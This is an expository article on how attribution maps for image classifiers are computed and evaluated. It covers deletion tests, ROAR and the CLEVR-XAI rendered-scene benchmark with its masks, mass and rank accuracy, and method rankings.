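# Rendered synthetic scenes with known parts and label rules for testing attribution methods

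## Attribution maps and why they are hard to check

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each of a set of labels. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph "baseball bat". The network may have used the bat, or it may have used the player and the glove, which appear in many pictures of bats. The label would be the same either way, so it doesn't show which of these the network used.

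An attribution method scores each pixel or region of an input for its contribution to a network's output. Drawn as an image, the scores form an attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map. Engineers use these maps to catch networks that reach right answers through accidental patterns in the data. The maps are hard to check because there is no separate record of what the network used. Rendered test scenes are an attempt to supply that record. Researchers generate the images with a graphics program, so they decide which objects appear and which rule ties them to the label.

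### How the main methods work

The simplest method, usually called Gradient, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute all the derivatives in one backward pass and keep the largest absolute value among each pixel's colour channels. A pixel is bright in the resulting map if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that the derivative shows what would make a picture more or less like a car, whereas the user asked what in the picture is evidence for a car.

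Integrated Gradients repairs a different defect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so Gradient gives $x$ no credit for an output that $x$ alone produced. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, normally a black one, which stands for the absence of content, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real picture:

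$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, which gives 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to the output for the picture minus the output for the baseline.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer. In its basic form, each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to each one's contribution (its activation times the connection weight), and the total stays constant down to the pixels. A pixel can have negative relevance, which means it is evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues define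 LRP by constraints and leave the exact division open, so several LRP rules exist and can produce different maps.

Guided Backpropagation (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014, *Striving for Simplicity*) changes how the gradient is computed. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at every ReLU unit that was off during the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative value on the way back. The resulting maps are sharper, but they no longer show a true gradient.

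Grad-CAM uses the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that record where certain patterns occur in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid, weight the grid by that average, add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet.

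LIME and RISE use only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) cuts the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the network's output each time. It then fits a linear model with a few terms to those outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the patches' scores. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the picture by each of many random soft-edged masks, then averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the network gave the masked picture. Pixels that tend to be visible when the score is high come out bright in the map.

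### Judging by eye

These procedures can give quite different maps for the same picture, and looking at them is a poor way to choose between them. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the Guided Backpropagation map for "cat" is nearly the same as the one for "dog". Samek and colleagues use the example of a handwritten 3. A map that covers the whole digit looks sensible but doesn't show why the network chose 3 over 8. A useful map would mark the gap on the left, where an 8 has a stroke. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produce maps that depend neither on the network nor on the process that generated its data. They compare such methods to edge detection, which needs no trained network.

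### Deleting pixels

One automatic check, which Samek and colleagues developed for colour images, ranks the regions by their scores, overwrites the top ones, and measures how fast the network's output falls. Petsiuk and colleagues derived two widely used scores from this check. Their deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so a smaller area is better. Their insertion score measures the same area as those pixels are added to a blurred canvas, and should be large.

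The flaw is that a picture with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data. Researchers call this difference between training and test images distribution shift. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the score may drop simply because the network was not trained on such images. Deletion and insertion can even add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted on a plain canvas for a balloon.

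Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with the mean colour. The accuracy of a network that had scored 76.68% on clean pictures fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information a network needs, so lost information cannot explain most of the drop to 0.5%.

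For each attribution method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR) overwrites the highest-ranked fraction of pixels in every training and test picture, trains five networks from scratch, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from random deletion. One test used artificial data with 16 input numbers, only 4 of which carried information, and the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the 4 useful ones remained.

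Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of retraining, which is that the network under test is no longer the one the map describes. They also acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a piece of information is gone. In the baseball picture, the original network might use the bat, and the map might correctly mark it. ROAR then overwrites the bat, the new network learns the label from the glove, and accuracy hardly changes, so the correct map gets a bad score.

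Later work has improved the deletion test but has not resolved all its problems. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a test called ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted area alone can leak the class, and it replaced retraining with imputation, which fills in the missing pixels with estimated values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports a trade-off in choosing these values: those that remove information well also push the picture out of the training distribution sooner, and using an inpainting model does not fix this. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that deletion and insertion scores measure only the output, and an altered picture may produce that output through different internal computations from the original.

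### Comparing the map with the expected object

The other common check compares the map with a box or outline that someone has drawn around the labeled object, without altering the image. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which scores a method by the share of its maps whose highest point falls inside the object. A stricter variant thresholds the map and computes its intersection over union with the object, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

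Both versions assume that the network used the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network used the road as evidence for "car", a map that highlights the road is correct, but the test gives it a lower score. Kim and colleagues describe this as confounding the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model, and their conference slides present the usual practice under the heading "What Looks Good (as Expected) is Correct". High accuracy doesn't rule out the problem, because a network can score well by relying on accidental patterns that the test pictures share with its training data. The test therefore penalises maps for showing unexpected evidence, which is what people most want them to reveal.

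*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) lists other, smaller faults. The main object in ordinary photographs is often in the middle, so a method that always points to the centre does well at the pointing game. Intersection over union favours maps that fill the object's whole outline, although a classifier may need only part of the object.

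Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between errors caused by damage to the image, by the network, and by the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, such as the rule that an input with no influence on the function must score zero. Axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value and sets the output. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change from their baseline values, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". The right attribution can therefore be disputed even when the function is fully known, and no test set can be designed to remove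 that difficulty.

### What a designed scene offers

A graphics program that generates a scene keeps a list of every object with its position and attributes. From that list it can produce a pixel-exact outline of each object without a human annotator. The designers also choose the label rule, which determines a scene's label or answer from its contents. They can make the background uninformative, as Arras and colleagues do with a plain grey surface, so that a model cannot use grass or road as a cue for the object. They can also render a scene again without one object, which shows the correctly lit floor behind it instead of the grey patch a deletion test would leave.

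Among existing test sets, CLEVR-XAI scores attribution maps against the objects a question is about, SMERF includes a check that the trained network follows the label rule, and FunnyBirds measures the importance of body parts by removing them.

Control over the scene is not control over the network, however. The label rule belongs to the designers. What the trained network in fact uses is its model reliance, and training guarantees only that the two agree on most of the training pictures. Take a set in which the rule is "label 1 if the scene contains a red cube", and suppose that, by oversight, a blue ball appears in every scene with the cube and in no other. Each object now predicts the label perfectly. At least four networks fit the data:

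| Scene | Label rule | Uses the cube | Uses the ball | Needs both | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cube alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training and test pictures come only from the first two rows, so all four networks reach 100% accuracy. A map that marks the ball is right for the second network and wrong for the first, but a test that takes the cube as the correct answer would mark it wrong for both. As in the baseball problem, the designers don't know what each network relies on, even though they know everything about the scene.

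The networks differ in the last two rows, and the scenes for those rows are easy to render. One option is to show an already trained network the cube alone and the ball alone and record its output. These pictures have none of the holes or hard edges of a deletion test, but the network wasn't trained on such scenes, so some distribution shift remains and the output may be partly accidental. The safer option, which Kim and colleagues take, is to include all four kinds of scene in the training set, labelled by the rule, and then measure accuracy on new pictures of each kind.

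Even if a network passes on every row, the results show only which object its output depends on. The network may recognise the cube by one corner or by the shadow. A ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that a test counts as relevant, usually covers the whole object, so it still assumes that the network uses the whole object.

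## CLEVR-XAI: finding the relevant objects from the question

In the simplest designed scenes, the classes differ in only one visible part, so the mask is the outline of that part. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, built such a dataset, an8Flower, which they believed was the first made for evaluating explanation methods. They gave a ready-made 3D plant model a different distinguishing feature for each class. In the six-class version, the flower has a different colour in each class. A twelve-class version adds six classes in which the stem's colour varies instead. A third version has two classes, one with balls on the flower and one with thorns on the stem.

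For each class, Oramas and colleagues turned the plant through a full circle and saved 40 views. They took five crops from each view and rotated each crop by five different angles, which made 1,000 images per class. To score an attribution map, they thresholded it at a range of values and measured its intersection over union with the distinguishing part at each threshold.

The mask is well founded in the six-class version because a network can only use the flower's colour to tell the classes apart. It is less well founded in the two-class version, where a network could classify every plant correctly by detecting only thorns and assigning thornless plants to the other class. A mask over the balls would then mark something the network never used.

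The larger limitation is that the images vary little. Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, point out that each image contains a single flower, always of the same size. The images therefore don't test whether a map can pick out one object among several similar ones. A procedure that marked any brightly coloured region, without using the network, might do well on them. Osman and colleagues wanted scenes with many objects and a way to identify which ones mattered, and they found both in an existing generator called CLEVR.

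### The CLEVR generator

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) created the *CLEVR* dataset to test visual question answering, in which a network is given an image and must answer an English question about it. The name partly refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. The dataset has 100,000 images and about a million questions.

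Each image starts as a scene graph, a list of three to ten randomly generated objects with their attributes, positions and relations. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours, which gives 96 kinds. The relations are "left", "right", "in front" and "behind", and each has an exact geometric definition. For instance, one object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground. The 3D program Blender then renders the scene. No two objects may intersect, and every object must be at least partly visible. The lights and camera shift slightly from image to image.

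Each question exists both as an English sentence and as a functional program, a series of small operations that runs on the scene graph and returns the answer. The program for "How many red things are there?" is

`count(filter_color(red, scene()))`

which reads from the inside out: take all the objects, keep the red ones, count them. In CLEVR this program is the label rule. It works on the list of objects and never touches the pixels, so it makes no recognition errors. The functions that matter most for what follows are these:

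| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | nothing | all objects in the image |
| `filter_color`, `filter_shape` and so on | a set of objects and a value | the objects in the set with that value |
| `unique` | a set of objects | the one object in it, or an error if the set does not hold exactly one |
| `relate` | an object and a direction | all objects lying in that direction from it |
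| `same_size`, `same_color` and so on | an object | all other objects that share the attribute |
| `query_color`, `query_shape` and so on | an object | the value of that attribute |
| `count`, `exist` | a set of objects | a number; yes or no |

The generator draws its questions from 90 families, each with one program template and an average of four English wordings. It discards questions that have no definite answer. For example, it discards "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" if several cubes lie to the right of the sphere, which the `unique` function detects. It also discards this question if the scene has only one cube, because the sphere would then be irrelevant.

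The generator also balances the answers within each question family, so that a question's wording reveals little about its answer. Johnson and colleagues checked this with a network that was given the questions but not the images. It scored close to the rate for guessing on questions about size and material (50%, two values each), shape (33.3%, three values) and colour (12.5%, eight values). A network that answers such questions correctly must therefore be using the image, so it makes sense to ask which part it used. This inference is weaker for counting questions, because the text-only network answered 42% of them correctly.

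### From CLEVR to CLEVR-XAI

The public CLEVR images don't include object masks, so Osman and colleagues used the generator to make 10,000 new scenes and rendered each one twice. The second rendering has no lights and gives every object its own flat colour, so the pixels of each colour form a mask of the visible part of one object. Without lights there are no shadows, so the masks exclude them, although Osman and colleagues acknowledge that a network could in principle use a shadow to recognise a shape.

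The first release, simply-CLEVR, has only simple questions, which ask about one attribute of one object and mention no other object, as in "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each image started with one question each about shape, colour, size and material, and removing ill-posed questions reduced the total from 40,000 to 39,761. The enlarged set, CLEVR-XAI, adds 100,000 complex questions, ten per image, generated exactly as in ordinary CLEVR. About 36% of them query an attribute, 24% involve counting, 18% compare the attributes of two objects, 13% concern existence and 9% compare the sizes of two groups. The programs for simple questions have four to six functions, while those for complex questions have up to 24, with a mean of 11.

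Osman and colleagues trained a Relation Network on the original CLEVR training set and used the new images only to compute and score maps. In this network, a few convolutional layers turn the image into a coarse grid, and an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence, condenses the question into a list of numbers. Further layers process every pair of grid cells together with the question, add up the results and choose one of 28 possible answers. Osman and colleagues chose this design because it does well on CLEVR and consists almost entirely of common layers, so an unusual architecture would not distort the comparison. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly.

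The new scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes, so scoring the maps on them avoids the distribution shift that affects deletion tests.

### Why questions instead of class labels

In CLEVR-XAI, the same picture needs a different map for each question, whereas in image classification a picture usually has one label and needs one map. If one question is about the cyan sphere and the next is about a brown cylinder, a correct map has to highlight the sphere for the first and the cylinder for the second. Osman and colleagues call this property selectivity, and give it as their main reason for preferring questions to class labels.

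A short calculation shows how strict the requirement is. Suppose a method ignores the question and produces one fixed map per image, as an edge detector would. Take four questions about four different objects. The objects occupy separate pixels, apart from a few at their borders, so the shares of the map's total score that fall on them can add up to at most about 1. The average share on the correct object is then at most about a quarter, however good the map looks. (If two questions concern the colour and the shape of the same object, the mask does not change, because a mask records only position.)

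An experiment in *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) used CLEVR-XAI without its questions, training an ordinary classifier to name a material from the image alone. The same image can be labeled "metal" for one object and "rubber" for another, and the classifier reached only about 58% accuracy, little better than guessing between two materials. To make the task workable, the experimenters kept only scenes in which at least 60% of the objects share the queried material. Accuracy rose to about 91.5%, but no single object was the target any more, and they scored the attribution maps against all the objects together.

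### Turning a program into masks

For a simple question, the program itself identifies the relevant object. Complex questions take more work, and Osman and colleagues define several masks for them, using the sets of objects that the program produces along the way. One of their examples is the question "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" The sphere in the scene is small and brown, and the program runs as follows:

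| Step | Function | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | all objects |
| 2 | `filter_material` (metal) | the shiny objects, including the small brown sphere and a large purple cylinder |
| 3 | `filter_shape` (sphere) | the small brown sphere, as a set of one |
| 4 | `unique` | the small brown sphere, as a single object |
| 5 | `same_size` | the other small objects: a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube |
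| 6 | `exist` | yes |

The Unique mask covers the objects that the `unique` functions return. Here the only `unique` function is at step 4, so the mask covers the small brown sphere. A question that refers to several individual objects has several `unique` steps, and its mask covers all of those objects.

Osman and colleagues build the Unique First-non-empty mask by going backward through the program from the answer and taking the first non-empty set of objects. Step 6 returns only "yes". Step 5 returns the three other small objects, so the mask includes these, along with the sphere, because it always includes the Unique objects. If there had been no other small objects, step 5 would have returned an empty set, the search would have continued to step 4, and the mask would have covered only the sphere.

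The Union mask covers every object returned by any step after `scene`. Step 2 adds the large purple cylinder, which the program later removes when it filters by shape. The All Objects mask covers every object in the picture, regardless of the question. Each of these masks contains the one before it.

The Single Object mask exists only for simple questions. For the same scene, such a question might be "What color is the shiny sphere?" Its program has the same first four steps and ends with `query_color`, which returns "brown". The mask covers the sphere, which is the output of step 4.

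The masks differ a lot in size. The network takes images of 128 by 128 pixels, so Osman and colleagues shrank the masks to match, keeping every pixel that an object touched even slightly. The last column of the table below gives the mean mask size as a share of the image's 16,384 pixels.

| Mask | Questions that have it | Mean number of objects | Mean number of pixels | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
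| Single Object | 39,761 | 1 | 428 | 2.6% |
| Unique | 89,873 | 2.0 | 837 | 5.1% |
| Unique First-non-empty | 99,786 | 2.5 | 1,042 | 6.4% |
| Union | 99,786 | 4.8 | 1,958 | 12.0% |
| All Objects (complex questions) | 100,000 | 6.5 | 2,650 | 16.2% |

About a tenth of the complex questions have no Unique mask. Osman and colleagues show an example whose program has two branches and no `unique` function. The first branch starts with the large objects and ends with a large purple cube, and the second starts with the green objects and ends with no objects. The Unique First-non-empty mask contains only the purple cube, while the Union mask contains two large cubes and a small green cylinder.

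### Why no single mask is correct for a complex question

A program is one way to reach the answer, but the network need not follow it. In the sphere example, the answer is "yes" if there is at least one other small object. The grey cube alone is enough evidence for this, but the Unique First-non-empty mask also includes the purple cylinder and the cyan cube. The Unique mask includes too little, because it leaves out the grey cube, which the network needs to determine that the answer is "yes".

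The Union mask also depends on an arbitrary choice, the order of the program's filters. The program filters by material and then by shape. If it filtered by shape first, the answer would be the same, but the large purple cylinder would not be in any intermediate set, so the mask would exclude it.

Johnson and colleagues had already noticed that a question can sometimes be answered from fewer objects than its program uses. In their example, a scene contains a small brown cube, a grey cylinder and a large brown cube at the back, and the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The program singles out the cylinder and then the large cube, so a Unique mask would cover both. But since both cubes are brown, a network can answer correctly by finding either cube and ignoring the cylinder. Johnson and colleagues use the term "effective question" for the shortest program that gives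 the right answer for a particular scene, which here is "What color is the cube?"

Some evidence suggests that networks take such shortcuts. Johnson and colleagues tested several networks on questions about attributes and found that errors increased with the length of the effective question but showed no clear relation to the length of the full question. They also examined questions that can be answered using position in the image. For example, if a question is about the purple cube in front of a yellow sphere, and the front half of the scene contains only one purple cube, a network can find the cube without using the sphere. Their strongest network did significantly worse on attribute questions after they removed those that allowed this shortcut. These results show that an object named in the question may have no influence on a correct answer. However, the networks tested are all older and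 weaker than the Relation Network, which may not behave the same way.

If the correct answer to an `exist` question is "no", no object in the scene matches the description, so there is nothing to mark. Osman and colleagues exclude these questions when they score maps.

Simple questions are much safer, though not perfectly safe. In a scene where everything is metal, a network could infer the cyan sphere's material from any other object. But a network that must also handle scenes with mixed materials is unlikely to learn this shortcut, so the Single Object mask is the most defensible of the five. For complex questions, Osman and colleagues score each method against the other four masks, which at least shows whether a result depends on the choice of mask.

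### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Osman and colleagues introduced two measures to compare a map with a mask. Let $R_p$ be the score that the map gives to pixel $p$, let $GT$ be the set of pixels in the mask, and let $K$ be their number. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in GT} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. It takes the $K$ pixels with the highest scores, a set written $P_{\text{top }K}$, and measures what fraction of them lie inside the mask:

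$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_{\text{top }K} \cap GT|}{K}$$

Mass accuracy and rank accuracy both run from 0 to 1. A map that gives every pixel equal relevance has a mass accuracy equal to the mask's share of the image, about 0.03 for an average Single Object mask and 0.16 for All Objects. A random ordering of the pixels has the same expected rank accuracy. A given accuracy therefore means much less on a large mask than on a small one.

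The two measures can disagree sharply. Take an invented image of 4 by 4 pixels in which the relevant object fills the upper left corner, so that $K = 4$. The bold numbers in these two maps lie inside the mask:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{17} & \mathbf{0} & 0 & 0 \\ \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{0} & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{3} & \mathbf{3} & 2 & 2 \\ \mathbf{3} & \mathbf{3} & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

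The values in map A sum to 20, of which 17 lies on the object, so its mass accuracy is 0.85. Its four highest pixels are the 17 and the three 1s, and only the 17 is inside the mask, so its rank accuracy is 0.25. The values in map B sum to 36, of which 12 lies on the object, so its mass accuracy is 0.33. But its four highest pixels are the four in the mask, so its rank accuracy is 1.

Which map is better depends on what the network used. If it recognised the object by one corner, map A is nearly perfect, but its rank accuracy is lower because the rest of the object is dark. If it used the whole object, map B ranks the pixels correctly but puts most of its score on the background, and rank accuracy does not measure this.

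A single stray pixel also affects the measures differently. If one background pixel in map B rises from 2 to 50, mass accuracy falls by more than half, from 0.33 to 0.14. Rank accuracy falls by a quarter, from 1 to 0.75, because the stray pixel takes just one of the four top places. Osman and colleagues note more generally that rank accuracy reflects the overall ordering, while mass accuracy shows where a few very high scores lie.

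They present both measures as an improvement on intersection over union, which rewards maps for filling the object's outline. For mass accuracy this is correct, as map A shows. Rank accuracy keeps more of the old fault than they suggest. If a fraction $r$ of the top $K$ pixels lies in the mask, the top pixels and the mask share $rK$ pixels and together cover $2K - rK$, so their intersection over union is

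$$\frac{rK}{2K - rK} = \frac{r}{2 - r}$$

This rises whenever $r$ rises, so rank accuracy is intersection over union on another scale, with the threshold set so that the map selects as many pixels as the mask contains. Users don't need to choose a threshold, but a map must still cover the whole object to get a full score.

### From three colour channels to one score

Both formulas take one non-negative score per pixel. Most attribution methods return three, for the red, green and blue channels, and some may be negative. Osman and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on how to combine them, so they tried ten ways, which they call pooling techniques.

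Suppose a pixel has the channel scores 4, −3 and 0. Adding them gives 1. Adding their absolute values gives 7, the largest absolute value is 4, the sum of squares is 25, and the square root of that sum is 5. The plain sum lets evidence for and against the answer cancel out. The other four techniques ignore the sign, so a pixel that counts strongly against the answer looks just as relevant as one that supports it. Some other variants set negative scores to zero before combining the channels.

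The choice can change a method's result even when the map contains no new information. Squaring every score in map B doesn't change the order of the pixels, so rank accuracy stays at 1. But the object now holds 36 of the total score of 84, so mass accuracy rises from 0.33 to 0.43. Squaring gives high scores a larger share of the total, which raises mass accuracy for any map whose highest scores are already on the object. Osman and colleagues report each method with the pooling that suited it best on each measure. For mass accuracy this was generally a sum of squares, and for rank accuracy it was the largest absolute value.

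### The measures outside CLEVR-XAI

Other researchers have since used the two measures without the rendered scenes. *xaitimesynth* (2026) includes both in a software package for artificial time series, where the designers again know which stretch of the data carries the signal. *Extremal Contours* (2025) applies both to 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO, using human annotations as masks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses rank accuracy with regions marked by experts.

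The formulas are the same for photographs, but no program links the marked region to the label. A high score therefore means only that the map agrees with the region annotators marked, as in the pointing game.

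## What CLEVR-XAI found and how far its ranking can be trusted

Arras and colleagues, the three researchers who built CLEVR-XAI, used it to compare attribution methods on one trained Relation Network. The network answered 93.3% of the questions in CLEVR's own test set correctly, slightly below the 95.5% its inventors had reported. On complex questions, its accuracy was 72.2% to 93.0% for the types that involve counting and 94.2% to 98.3% for the others, so the researchers left counting questions out of the comparison.

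CLEVR-XAI also scored only the maps for correct answers. After a wrong answer, the mask is a poor standard because the object in the question may or may not be the one the network used, and the paper has an example of each case. In the first, the network was asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown", and it seems to have used a small brown cylinder instead. All the methods got a mass accuracy of 0, although their maps were probably right about what the network had used. In the second, the network called a small red ball brown. The LRP map put 88% of its score on the ball, which suggests that the network found the right object but misread its colour.

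### The ranking

The table gives the mean scores for seven methods, two of which have not been introduced yet. Excitation Backprop is a form of LRP that passes on only positive contributions, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture. The scores use the Single Object mask for simple questions and the Unique mask for complex ones. The figures come from the preprint of the article that *Information Fusion* published in 2022.

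| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Complex, mass | Complex, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

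The article's abstract refers to ten methods, but its tables have eleven rows, and Samek also gives the number as eleven in a news item from BIFOLD, his research institute in Berlin. The counts probably differ because Excitation Backprop has its own row even though it is one setting of LRP. The table above omits VarGrad, Gradient×Input, Guided Grad-CAM and Deconvnet. Deconvnet did almost as badly as Grad-CAM, and the other three scored between 0.43 and 0.58 in mass accuracy on simple questions.

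The methods rank in much the same order for simple and complex questions. Their absolute scores are harder to compare, because the average Unique mask is about twice the size of the average mask for a simple question. A larger mask would produce roughly the same rise as Grad-CAM's, from 0.09 to 0.15, even if the maps were no better.

Arras and colleagues also scored the simple questions against a mask of all the objects in the scene. Subtracting one result from the other shows where the misplaced part of each map's score lies:

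| Method | On the target | On other objects | On the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

The background is plain grey, so a score there is hard to justify unless it falls on a shadow. A score on another object may be correct. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", a network has to distinguish it from the large cyan sphere and the tiny cyan cube, and its output may well depend on them. Scoring against the mask counts any such dependence as an error in the map. This matters most when comparing LRP with Integrated Gradients. On complex questions, LRP leads by 0.82 to 0.67 with the Unique mask and by 0.91 to 0.87 with the larger Union mask, but trails by 0.96 to 0.97 when the mask covers all objects. LRP's lead therefore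 depends largely on assuming that only the target matters.

Scores also vary a lot between pictures, which the averages don't show. For one question about the material of a large ball, the LRP map had a mass accuracy of 0.98, Gradient 0.25 and SmoothGrad 0.03. For a similar question about a large block, Gradient had 0.85 and SmoothGrad 0.75. The standard deviation of Gradient's mass accuracy on simple questions is 0.35, against 0.17 for LRP, so a single Gradient map is much less reliable than the method's average suggests.

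### How much the settings matter

Each score in the ranking applies to only one version of a method. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline image, made from the average colour of the training pictures. With the black baseline its inventors used, its mass accuracy and rank accuracy were both only 0.27, and its mass accuracy was well below that of the plain Gradient.

Much of this comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the method's formula, which is the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is large for every pixel of the grey floor, which takes up most of the picture. With a grey baseline, it is close to zero there, so the floor gets almost no score however the network uses it. The 3% that Integrated Gradients puts on the background is therefore partly a result of choosing a baseline that matches the floor, and a photograph has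 no single background colour that a baseline could match.

LRP is just as sensitive to its settings. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two units below it. The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions, which gives 3 and −1. The rule that did best on CLEVR-XAI ignores negative contributions and gives 2 and 0. Arras and colleagues used this rule in all the hidden layers and a special rule for the input layer. When they used the basic rule throughout (with a small constant to avoid division by zero), LRP did very poorly, although that rule works well for text.

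SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.05. With settings closer to its inventors' advice, at most 100 copies and a noise level of at least 0.10, it would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and been little better than Gradient. Guided Backpropagation gained about 0.10 when it altered the backward pass in every layer instead of only the convolutional ones. The same change brought Deconvnet close to zero.

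LRP maps can change even when the function the network computes stays the same. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them. After training, an engineer can merge such a layer into its neighbour without changing any of the network's outputs. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, did this to a Relation Network and scored LRP on CLEVR-XAI before and after. Rank accuracy stayed at 0.70 on simple questions, but rose from 0.54 to 0.63 on complex questions with the Union mask. Because the outputs are unchanged, this rise can only come from how LRP handles the layers.

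### Object size and confidence

Grad-CAM scores low partly because its maps are coarse. The Relation Network's four convolutional layers reduce a 128 by 128 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell stands for about 334 pixels, while the average small target covers 189. Even if only one cell were bright and it were centred on such an object, over 40% of the relevance would fall outside the mask, and the smoothing that enlarges the map to full size spreads it further.

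When Arras and colleagues kept only targets with more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM rose from 0.09 to 0.29 in mass accuracy and from 0.17 to 0.55 in rank accuracy. This fits the explanation, but some of the gain comes from target size alone, because a map that gave every pixel the same score would also rise in mass accuracy, from about 0.03 to at least 0.06. Grad-CAM's mass accuracy is about 3.5 times that of such a map across all targets and at most 4.8 times for large ones.

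Arras and colleagues suggest a second cause, which is that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid before using it. In a Relation Network, the question determines which places in the picture matter, and averaging over places discards much of that information. The second table supports this explanation. Only 28% of the score that Grad-CAM puts on objects is on the target, compared with about 80% for Guided Backpropagation. The average target takes up 16% of the objects' area.

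Large targets raise the scores of all the other methods too. Gradient's mass accuracy rises from 0.49 to 0.82, close to LRP's 0.91 on the same questions. The wide gaps in the ranking come mainly from small or partly hidden objects.

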